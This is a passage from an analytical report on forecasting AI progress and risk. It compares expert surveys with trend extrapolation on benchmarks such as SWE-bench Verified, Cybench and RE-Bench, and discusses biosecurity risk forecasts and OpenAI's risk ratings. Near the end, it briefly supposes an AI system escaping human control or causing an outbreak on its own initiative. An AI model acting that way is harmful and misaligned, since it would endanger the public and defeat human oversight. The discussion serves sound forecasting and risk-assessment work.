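| Many repeated cases | Rule | Partly. There are many scores, but few systems set records, and one release can move several benchmarks |
| Stable relations | Rule | Doubtful beyond the short term. Trends change with the period used to fit them |
| Quick feedback | Rule | Sometimes. Scores arrive within months, but distant milestones take years |
| Information outside the data | Adjustment | Often for people at AI companies, less often for outsiders |
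| Known coming events | Adjustment | Sometimes. A release date may be known, but its effect on scores rarely is |

The medical studies apply least directly to AI forecasting. A parole board's formula is fitted to data on thousands of earlier prisoners and then used on more prisoners of the same kind, whereas a forecaster of AI capabilities extends a curve beyond the range any system has reached. Grove and Meehl accept that a major social change can make a formula inaccurate, and they recommend rechecking old formulas, but they point out that the same change misleads experts, whose intuitions come from the same past. A broken trend is therefore a reason to widen the forecast's interval, but not in itself a reason to believe the date an expert predicts.

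Slow feedback also hurts both methods. A planner learns within weeks whether demand rose, so her company can discover that her small upward adjustments are useless. A forecaster who moves the date of full coding automation by 18 months may wait years to learn whether she was right, and even then she will have only one outcome. She can't have based her confidence in the adjustment on a record of similar ones.

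Dawes considered the objection that experts might do better over long periods. He replied that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that because experts are already less accurate than formulas, they would catch up only if the formulas' accuracy fell faster, which he had been given no reason to expect. In AI forecasting, it might fall faster because a small error in an exponential growth rate compounds. In the COVID-19 study, people's advantage was largest where a constant growth rate was a poor assumption. But they were forecasting a few weeks ahead and had news of specific restrictions, so their advantage doesn't show that anyone can foresee changes in growth years in advance.

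Adjustment is therefore most justified for near-term benchmark scores when the expert has specific, recent news. Suppose a trend projects a score of 70% on a benchmark by December, and the forecaster learns that in November the benchmark's owners will triple the computing budget for each attempt. The trend can't include that change, and she may have old results that show how much a larger budget raises scores. If she instead raises the forecast because AI companies seem to be moving fast, the trend probably already reflects most of what she has noticed.

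Experts can contribute good outside information without freely adjusting the forecast. Wittman's psychiatrists rated each patient, and the scale combined their ratings in the same way every time. An AI team could likewise ask its experts to record whether a larger testing budget, a new training method or a delayed release is coming, and fix in advance how far each answer moves the forecast. With so few past cases, the team would have to choose those amounts by judgement, and could reasonably start with equal ones. The experts would still decide what to look for, which Dawes found they do well.

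## How both approaches have scored on AI benchmarks

Benchmark forecasts can be checked within a year or two, so AI forecasters have a small track record on them but none on distant milestones. The most direct comparison between people and a fitted curve covers three benchmarks at the end of 2025. AI Digest, which publishes an AI newsletter, surveyed 421 people for their forecasts. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast the same benchmarks from release dates.

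### Three scores at the end of 2025

Epoch AI published the survey's medians beside the outcomes. The extrapolations below are the study's forecasts for January 2026. A minus sign means a forecast was too low.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the survey | Survey median | Extrapolation | Outcome | Survey error | Extrapolation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 87% | 80.9% | +7.1 | +6.1 |
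| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% | −20 | −16 |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 | −0.03 | −0.40 |

OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length, in December 2024 while the survey was open, so only some respondents saw the higher starting scores.

The extrapolation was closer than the survey by one point on SWE-bench Verified and by four on Cybench, but the survey was much closer on RE-Bench. A forecast of no progress after o3 would have missed by 9.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, 47 on Cybench and 0.52 on RE-Bench. The extrapolation and the survey were both more accurate than that on all three benchmarks, though only by two or three points on SWE-bench Verified.

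Averaging the two forecasts would not have beaten the better one on any benchmark, because the two always erred in the same direction, too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on the other two. The average would still have been more accurate than the worse forecast. On RE-Bench, it would have cut the extrapolation's error from 0.40 to about 0.21.

The extrapolation's small lead also depends on which of its forecasts is scored. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the table uses the high-elicitation forecasts, which draw on the best public agents. The low-elicitation forecasts, from the researchers' own simple agent, were 54% and 55%, both about 27 points too low. The high-elicitation forecasts are the fair comparison because the outcomes are the best scores anyone achieved. But the study published both, and forecasters using a fixed procedure would have to choose one as official before the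 results came in.

### Where the errors came from

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. On Cybench, the set of cybersecurity tasks, some did not extend the trend because they thought the tasks were hard. Many also expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, which would suggest that a model was good at hacking and attract scrutiny. This broken-leg adjustment was reasonable, but it made the forecasts four points less accurate than the extrapolation, which made no allowance for secrecy.

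The forecast was still 16 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues noticed that their low and high forecasts for Cybench were close together, probably because few people had yet worked on improving scores on it. A curve fitted to results from limited effort will underestimate later scores if somebody then tries hard, which may be what happened.

On SWE-bench Verified, the respondents and the study's curve both forecast a score of 87% or 88%, but the actual score was 80.9%. Respondents argued that reasoning models suit coding tasks, that AI companies compete on this benchmark and that scores usually climb quickly through the middle of an S-curve. These points all seem right. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the questions are flawed, which it considers too few to explain a stop near 80%. But flaws on that scale would put the practical ceiling at 90% to 95%, while the study's curve climbs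 towards 100%. In Epoch AI's own runs, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, so the forecasts were close to the most that any single system could have been expected to reach. Some of the error may also be due to chance.

RE-Bench provides the strongest evidence in favour of the human forecasters. The extrapolation, which relied on scores for eight models that METR had tested without much elicitation, added only 0.12 to the best score in a year. Respondents who forecast 1.2 or more argued that tasks with quick feedback would suit reasoning models and that developers would optimise for such tasks. They had noticed a change in how developers train AI that the study barely reflected, because nearly all the data came from before reasoning models.

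The median of 1.1 came from other respondents, though. Forecasts between 0.9 and 1.2 came mostly from people who relied on past rates of improvement, and it wasn't always clear which data they had used. So the median forecast, which beat the extrapolation, was probably largely an extrapolation done by hand. Some other people carelessly forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for the seven RE-Bench tasks.

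### How much three benchmarks can show

The RE-Bench outcome is less certain than the table suggests. It comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which was scored on only five of the seven tasks. RE-Bench averages the scores of its tasks, so if $m$ is the average that Gemini would have got on the other two, its full score is

$$\frac{5 \times 1.13 + 2m}{7}.$$

If $m$ were 0, which is what each task's starting code scores, the full score would be 0.81 and the extrapolation would be closer than the survey. The survey is closer if $m$ is above about 0.38. That seems likely for a system that averaged 1.13 on the other tasks, but the survey's near-perfect accuracy depends on two tasks without scores. Epoch AI also points out that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher than Gemini, in which case 1.1 was too low.

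The two forecasts also used different information. Some survey respondents answered before o3 and some after it. The study came out in early 2025, later than the survey, but its curve gave little weight to the newest kind of model. Refitting the curve a few months later would have changed its forecasts without adding any judgement about particular cases. A better result for the survey on RE-Bench may therefore reflect newer data more than respondents' judgement.

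The three benchmarks also aren't independent, since all of them test agents that write code and use a computer. Even if they were independent, one of two equally skilled methods would always do better on at least two of them, because three results can't split evenly.

"Expert" also overstates the respondents' experience. AI Digest recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. About 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and of those, 80% had five years or less. Half the respondents expected AGI, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2030. Expecting AGI early could have raised their benchmark forecasts, and respondents with dates up to 2030 did forecast faster progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But they scored about as well over the five benchmarks as people with later dates.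 The difference was small and slightly favoured the later dates ($p = 0.39$), so a reader can't tell from someone's AGI date whether to trust their benchmark forecasts.

### The same errors in months

A miss of 16 points on Cybench and 0.40 on RE-Bench are hard to compare because the scales differ. Converting both into time helps. For Cybench, the study's forecasts were 66% in January 2026 and 90% in December 2026, which is 11 months later. With $L(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the curve gets from 66% to the actual 82% in about

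$$11 \times \frac{L(0.82) - L(0.66)}{L(0.90) - L(0.66)} \approx 6 \text{ months}.$$

Progress on Cybench was therefore about six months ahead of the extrapolation. By the same calculation, progress was three months behind on SWE-bench Verified and, after dividing the scores by the study's ceiling of 1.67, about 17 months ahead on RE-Bench. These figures are rough because the study took its dates from a bootstrap and its scores from a single fit, which may not agree exactly. They still show that the extrapolation's errors differed in size much more than a count of two wins to one suggests.

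The outcomes also allow a partial check of the study's 95% intervals for the dates of reaching a high score.

| Target | Central date | 95% interval | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | 80.9%, not reached |
| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | 82%, not reached |
| Score of 1 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | 1.13 on five of seven tasks |

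Gemini 3 Pro passed the RE-Bench target about a year before the central date, near the early end of the interval. The interval contains the outcome, but it is nearly eight years wide, so this is only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

For the other two benchmarks, the scores at the end of 2025 rule out only the earliest dates. The first three months of the SWE-bench Verified interval had passed without a score of 90%. The Cybench interval is at greater risk of missing. The Cybench score was 82%, and the study's own curve takes about five months to rise from there to 90%. That gives a date around the end of May 2026, soon after the interval opens in April. If scores rose more than about 1.6 times as fast as the curve, they reached 90% before April and the interval missed.

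### The survey's intervals

For each benchmark, between 127 and 149 respondents chose to add an 80% interval to their forecast. Epoch AI counted how many of these intervals contained the outcome.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
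| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

OSWorld consists of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after writing the analysis, so the coverage figure may be based on the lower score.

Across all five benchmarks, about 81% of the 684 intervals contained the outcome, very close to the intended 80%. This is encouraging because people's intervals are usually too narrow. But everyone was forecasting the same five outcomes, and those who chose to give an interval may be more careful than the rest.

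Two opposite errors helped bring the survey's median FrontierMath forecast to 40%, so close to the 40.7% result that it looks like the survey's best forecast. Before o3, when the best score was 2%, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result. After OpenAI reported about 24% for o3, the median of later forecasts was about 10% too high. The pooled median fell between the two groups' medians. Forecasters who extrapolated from OpenAI's figure were also starting from a different measurement, because OpenAI had run its own tests. Epoch AI's tests decided the outcome, and o3 never scored above 18.7% in them.

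Epoch AI's reviewer made a bigger mistake in the same direction. In May 2025 he expected the top FrontierMath score to finish clearly above 50%, and he thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. He based this on simulations of benchmark progress and on the fact that about three-quarters of the problems were at graduate level or below. He now attributes the error to the difficulty levels, which did not match what is hard for AI, and to his strong reaction to o3.

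People did worse when the starting number was out of date. The survey also asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, the outcome was $30.4 billion, and only 57.7% of the 80% intervals contained it. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. Applying that multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the miss. The rest came from growth that hardly anyone foresaw. A limit on the age of the data would have removed the error due to the outdated figure, whoever made the forecast.

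### The contest of 2021

By 2025, forecasters had reason to be wary of low forecasts, because earlier forecasts had a bad record. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had made the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, started a contest on the platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be at the end of June in each of the next four years. The contest offered $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark.

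*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results of a forecasting contest. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the outcome was 50.3%. On MMLU, the forecast was 57.1% and the outcome was about 68%. Both outcomes were far into the upper tails of the forecast distributions. Scores on a video-recognition benchmark also rose faster than forecast, while scores on recognising deliberately distorted images rose more slowly.

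The MATH result came out on the day the forecasts closed. If it had been published a day later, the forecasters would have looked far better, even though they understood AI no better.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit had pushed the MMLU outcome outside his interval. He calls his MATH forecast quite poor, and was 90% sure that the outcome would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast without this limit. That forecast put 50.3%, the MATH score reached in 2022, at about the 75th percentile for 2026.

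Forecasters could not have extended a trend line for MATH in 2021, because only a couple of models had been tested on it. A fixed procedure could have used other benchmarks instead. A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested, in hindsight, checking how much scores usually rise soon after a benchmark appears. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word, the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year, which is very close to what happened on MATH. A rule based on first-year gains on many benchmarks requires no insight into mathematics, and it would have given a much wider interval than the forecasters did.

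In July 2022, Steinhardt then made his own forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, raised the MATH record to 69.6%, which was at the 41st percentile of his forecast. The MMLU result was at the 66th percentile. He had listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompting, and estimated how much each might add. Most of the improvements on his MATH list happened, but he had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data, which also helps. His list resembles Halstead and Lifland's list of what their model omits, except that he could check his within a year.

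In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt ranks the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus about level with himself, followed by AI experts, then superforecasters, then Hypermind. He was therefore assessing his own forecasts along with the others. The experts and superforecasters had predicted benchmark scores for 2024 rather than 2023, so he compared their predictions with Metaculus forecasts for 2024 instead of actual results.

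A forecaster could have corrected Hypermind's MMLU forecast for June 2023 using only existing papers. The median forecast was 72.5%, but Steinhardt had already calculated that combining two published methods would give 74.2%.

### The tournament of 2022

The experts and superforecasters in Steinhardt's ranking came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasts Hadshar later fed into Epoch's model. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the tournament's organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the probability that each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

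| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more on all four questions. The four outcomes were not independent, since better language models drove them all, so the experts' true advantage is much smaller than the roughly 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the ratios. Over all 38 questions in the tournament, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

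At least one participant in the tournament cited Steinhardt's first results and took them "as a warning to not underestimate future progress". In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for the MATH benchmark in 2024 was only 55%, and Google's Minerva model reached 50% at about the time they were answering. They raised their forecasts in the final stage, but these were still too low.

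The Forecasting Research Institute also compared people with two fixed rules on the same questions. One rule forecast no change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of all the forecasts was better than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. It may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and it did not beat the trend rule.

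This result looks more like Meehl's than any other in the AI literature, but it is limited evidence about AI forecasting. The 38 questions covered AI and other topics, including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Many were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and a rule that forecasts no change is hard to beat on those. The forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The published summary does not separate the rules' scores on AI from their scores on other topics.

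A rough calculation suggests that a trend rule would have worked much better on some AI questions than on others. On MMLU, a straight line through 44% in 2020 and 68% in mid-2022 reaches a little over 90% by mid-2024. The outcome was over 86%, so the line would have done well where the superforecasters did badly. On MATH, a straight line through 6.9% in August 2021 and 50.3% in June 2022 passes 100% before the end of June 2023. The rule needs an S-curve there, but many different S-curves fit two points.

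Taking a median also matters in the 2025 survey, where the medians pool the views of 345 to 380 people per benchmark and are compared with a single curve. A team that relies on one or two experts should expect less accurate forecasts than those medians, even if its experts are as good as the respondents.

### Forecasts for 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasters have mostly overestimated the pace of AI progress. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that progress had run at 75% of the pace in the group's scenario, *AI 2027*, which means that the 16 months since its publication had covered about 12 months of the scenario. The group was grading its own work, and the single percentage combines measurable quantities with events that are open to interpretation.

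The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, relative to other respondents in the 2025 survey, Kokotajlo and a colleague did worst on RE-Bench, and another colleague did worst on SWE-bench Verified. All three had expected faster progress than occurred. Moving all forecasts earlier, on the assumption that experts are too cautious about AI, would have made the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts more accurate and these three people's forecasts less accurate.

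Cotra came third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey, but her 2026 forecast for the 50% time horizon was too cautious. She published it in mid-January, and she writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March it already seemed clearly too low.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a larger panel's forecasts, which come due at the end of 2026. The survey opened on 20 April and asked for the longest time horizon at 80% success that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

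For comparison, a fixed rule can project forward from 1.5 hours over the 255 days from the start of the survey to the end of the year. METR's three doubling times give very different horizons.

| Data in METR's fit | Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.7 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 5.8 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 11 hours |

These doubling times are for the 50% horizon, but METR finds that the two trends are very similar. The experts' median is slightly below even the slowest of the three. It almost exactly matches what the older rule of thumb, a doubling every seven months, would give. The median alone doesn't show whether the experts used that rule or expected a slowdown.

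On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened and three days before it closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The increase from the panel's starting figure was already most of the growth that the experts had expected by December. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run an evaluation and often more to publish it, so the measurement was probably under way when the panel received that figure, and the result doesn't show that AI doubled its horizon in 18 days. As with the revenue question, the starting figure was already out of date when the panel received it.

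The experts could still look right. METR's list had no time horizons for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), a secondary source, found no 80% figure for any newer frontier model as of October. If METR publishes nothing higher by the end of December, the best published value will remain 3.1 hours. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours would then score well, and the post-2023 trend's forecast of 5.8 hours would score badly, even if AI had kept improving.

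Trend extrapolation also underestimated recent progress on a less familiar measure, the time horizon of AI systems that have to answer without writing out any intermediate reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, *Think Fast* gave a median forecast that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is imprecise because the model solves nearly all of their tasks, and the full range is 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes exceeds the forecast for 2028, and the middle of the likelier range is close to the forecast for 2030.

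## Forecasting AI risks when few outcomes can be checked

People who forecast AI risks rarely find out how accurate they were, unlike people who forecast benchmark scores. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached a certain level on a virology test. Such an epidemic is very unlikely under either estimate, so its absence in 2028 would be little evidence that the forecasts were accurate.

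Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 0.3% chance each year and another gives it 1.5%. Each year without the event favours the lower forecast by a ratio of only $0.997/0.985 \approx 1.012$, so it would take about 250 such years to favour that forecast by 20 to 1. The two Brier scores for a year without the event are 0.000009 and 0.000225, both very close to the best possible score of zero.

Forecasts of the most severe events can't be usefully scored. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 0.5% chance to "unrecoverable loss of control" by the end of the year, meaning that AI systems would be operating outside any human control and could withstand even the US military. Nobody would be scoring forecasts after such an event, and if it doesn't happen, almost any other low probability will score about as well as hers.

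Definitions can also make outcomes hard to check. "Human-caused" usually covers both laboratory accidents and deliberate releases, but scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. After another epidemic like it, forecasters might never learn whether the event they forecast had happened.

A forecast can also change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, a forecast about computer chips that the industry helped to fulfil by adopting it as a plan. Risk forecasts are more likely to help prevent what they predict. The experts in the 2025 study put the epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also blocked attempts to get around their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If a government acts because of the higher estimate, the forecast has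 been useful, and a year without an epidemic afterwards is no evidence against it. A forecaster can add the condition "if nobody introduces new safeguards", but once somebody does, the forecast can't be scored.

### OpenAI's risk levels

A few AI risk questions have resolved. AI Digest's 2025 survey, whose benchmark forecasts were mostly close, also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking catastrophic risks, rated risk as low, medium, high or critical. Epoch AI reports the median forecasts and the outcomes.

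| Risk area | Change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The autonomy question resolved when OpenAI rated its o3-mini model medium risk. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) resolved the cybersecurity question when it came out on 25 February, five weeks after the survey closed.

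The chemical and biological question was harder to resolve. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework with one that rates biological and chemical capability separately from nuclear and radiological risks. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, a progress report on the survey, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) therefore expected to mark the question as ambiguous. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as high under the new biological and chemical category. The survey's final results list the answer as yes.

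That decision changes how good the forecasters look. With the question included, the three medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Without it, the average is 0.14. A locked procedure should state in advance what happens if a company rewrites its scale.

Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much AI could help non-experts create biological threats. That may be right, but OpenAI's high rating for ChatGPT agent is weak evidence for it. The threshold for a high rating is that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the agent met this threshold and was taking a precautionary approach. It gave the same explanation for GPT-5 soon afterwards. According to the LessWrong post *ChatGPT Agent evals and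 safeguards*, ChatGPT agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities, yet OpenAI had decided that o3 was below the threshold.

The 30% was therefore a forecast of a company's decision. A forecaster could have judged the biology perfectly and still been wrong because she misjudged how cautious OpenAI would be. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results behind these ratings. Binksmith and colleagues note that in February the company had said it expected its models to cross the biological threshold "in the near future", so it later ruled on its own forecast. A result from an outside laboratory would be a better thing to forecast.

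### What experts expected of AI in biology

The Forecasting Research Institute's study used some targets that outsiders can check. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had worked on both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the epidemic risk under 13 scenarios of what AI might be able to do, and forecast when AI would gain those capabilities.

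One scenario used the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%. Most participants in the forecasting study thought that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute checked with SecureBio, one of the test's developers, and found that o3 had done so by April 2025.

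Read literally, the experts' answers then put the epidemic risk near 1.5%. But the institute surveyed a different group later that year, and their median for a similar event in 2028 was still 0.3%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the groups differed and the later definition also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Perhaps people overestimate how much a test result would change their minds. A model's success may also convince them that the test was less relevant to real attacks than they had thought.

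*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the later survey, in which 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the result of a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. One group could use only the internet, while the other also had language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The table gives the share of novices who completed all three tasks.

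| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two results was not statistically significant. Forecasts had been far too low for the virology test but were far too high for this trial. Answering questions about an experiment and helping a beginner carry one out are different abilities, and a forecaster who raised all her forecasts about AI and biology after seeing o3's test score would have predicted the trial's result less accurately.

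The trial also gives some idea of how much a good record on questions that resolve helps with those that don't. The 15 forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately had a median outbreak forecast of 0.18%, close to the whole group's 0.3%. But the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than seventyfold difference, so selecting them would have left most of the disagreement about outbreaks in place. Learning the result didn't settle much either. Of the 65 people who took a follow-up survey, 26 lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

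### A chain of conditional probabilities

Nobody can fit a trend line to catastrophes that haven't happened. A fixed procedure for risk can instead split the event into steps and multiply their probabilities:

$$P(A, B, C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B).$$

The vertical bar means "given that". For each factor, the forecaster publishes a value, its source and a rule for updating the value. Here is an example with invented numbers.

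| Factor | Value | Source | When it can be scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a repeat of the trial by the end of 2027 finds that at least 25% of novices with AI succeed | 0.2 | A named panel's median forecast | End of 2027 |
| B: given A, somebody attempts a biological attack with AI's help in 2028 | 0.1 | A count of past attempts, with a fixed adjustment for better AI | Perhaps years later |
| C: given A and B, the attack kills more than 100,000 people | 0.05 | An expert survey with fixed wording | Probably never |

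The product of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 is 0.001, or 0.1%. Doubling every factor raises the product to 0.8%, and halving every factor lowers it to 0.0125%. A forecaster who thinks each factor could be twice as high or half as high therefore has a 64-fold range for the answer.

Doubling any one estimate doesn't look outrageous, because few people could say with confidence that, for example, C should be 5% rather than 10%. An expert who wants a frightening answer can therefore get one through three modest changes. Committing to sources before anyone calculates the product makes this harder.

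When a forecast multiplies three factors and each is off by twofold, the product is off by eightfold if all three errors point the same way. If the errors are independent and each is typically about twofold, the typical error in the product is $2^{\sqrt{3}}$, or about 3.3-fold. But if one pessimistic panel supplies all three numbers, its pessimism affects each of them and the errors compound. Drawing the factors from different sources makes this less likely.

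The conditions matter as much as the numbers. Past attempts mostly date from before capable AI, so they say little directly about B given A. The chain also covers only one route to disaster, and an epidemic can start without A. If $c$ is the probability of the condition, $r_1$ the risk when it holds and $r_0$ the risk when it doesn't, the total is

$$r = c\,r_1 + (1-c)\,r_0.$$

The formula gives a quick check on the forecasts of the study's experts. With $r = 0.3\%$ and $r_1 = 1.5\%$, $c$ can be at most 20%, even if $r_0$ is zero. Medians need not satisfy the formula exactly, but this limit fits the experts' belief that AI was years away from matching the virologists.

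A chain's main advantage is that part of it can be scored. If the repeated trial reaches 25%, A becomes 1 and the forecast for this route rises from 0.1% to 0.5% without anyone using discretion. If it doesn't, the panel scores poorly on A only if it had been confident that the trial would reach 25%. C remains a guess, but readers can see that it is one. A team could also ask its panel for the final probability directly and publish it beside the product, since the two can differ widely, as superforecasters' direct and model-based answers did on transformative AI.

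Chains also help people decide what to do. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether her actions would change it, so they recommend conditional forecasts. The study's drop from 1.25% to 0.4% implies that the two safeguards together would remove about two-thirds of the risk in that scenario.

### Forecasts and safety margins

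An expert who believes that a catastrophe has a 1% chance may be tempted to say 5% because she fears that nobody will act on 1%. Her motive is decent, but 5% is not her real forecast. If she does this for 200 such risks and her beliefs are right, about two of the events will happen, rather than the ten expected at 5%.

If a forecaster believes a risk is 1% but reports 5% to be safe, her expected Brier score worsens by only $0.04^2 = 0.0016$, so scoring won't expose the change soon. Her readers can't undo it either. If her manager also multiplies by five to be safe, the original 1% becomes 25%. A funder who compares several risks will then move money away from those whose forecasters were honest.

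The margin belongs in the decision rule. Suppose a safeguard costs $K$, a catastrophe would cost $H$, and the safeguard removes a share $s$ of the risk. Then it is worth having if the probability $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{K}{sH}.$$

A safeguard that costs $20 million and halves the risk of a $100 billion catastrophe is justified if $p$ is above 0.04%. The chain's estimate of 0.1% exceeds that threshold. $H$ already includes the harm's severity, so raising $p$ because the harm would be terrible counts severity twice. A team that distrusts its forecast can instead divide the threshold by five and act at 0.008%, which lets everyone see how much extra caution it has chosen and what that caution costs.

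OpenAI partly followed this approach with ChatGPT agent. Keren Gu, a safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025) that the company lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm but had activated its safeguards anyway. These included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. That seems sensible, but OpenAI used a single label, "high", for both what it believed about the model and what it had decided to do. The survey question would have been much easier to interpret if OpenAI had published a probability that the model met the threshold and, separately, whether the safeguards were on.

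Sarma and colleagues build a margin into decisions by advising governments to base security policies on the shorter plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is worse than building a testing programme too early. They also warn that this argument can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. Stating the margin explicitly at least lets people debate its size.

Locking a risk forecast can be dangerous, though. A team that had locked in the experts' dates for the virology test would have kept publishing a low risk estimate after April 2025, unless its rules covered an AI model passing early. New kinds of hazard are a bigger problem. The chain above assumes a human attacker, so it leaves out the risk that an AI system causes an outbreak on its own initiative. An expert who finds signs of such behaviour should be able to adjust the forecast without waiting for the next version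 of the forecasting model.

She can issue an alert without changing the forecast or giving a new probability. She would sign and date it, describe the hazard and the evidence, and ask for a specific action, such as holding a release for two weeks of tests. The old forecast stays on the record and still gets scored, and the next version of the chain can include the missing route. If she thinks the probability is higher, she can also publish her own all-things-considered forecast.

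Under this arrangement, busy officials may see an official 0.1% next to a memo raising concerns and rely on the 0.1%, so the decision rule has to require them to respond to the alert. Sarma and colleagues are wary of trip wires that set off a fixed response, because AI has already passed professional exams and other striking thresholds without much change in policy, and people argue about what a threshold means once it is crossed. A compulsory review within a few days is less demanding and probably easier to keep to. Somebody should also count the false alarms, or experts will start to use alerts the way they once used inflated probabilities.

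## When a benchmark or a trend changes after the procedure is locked

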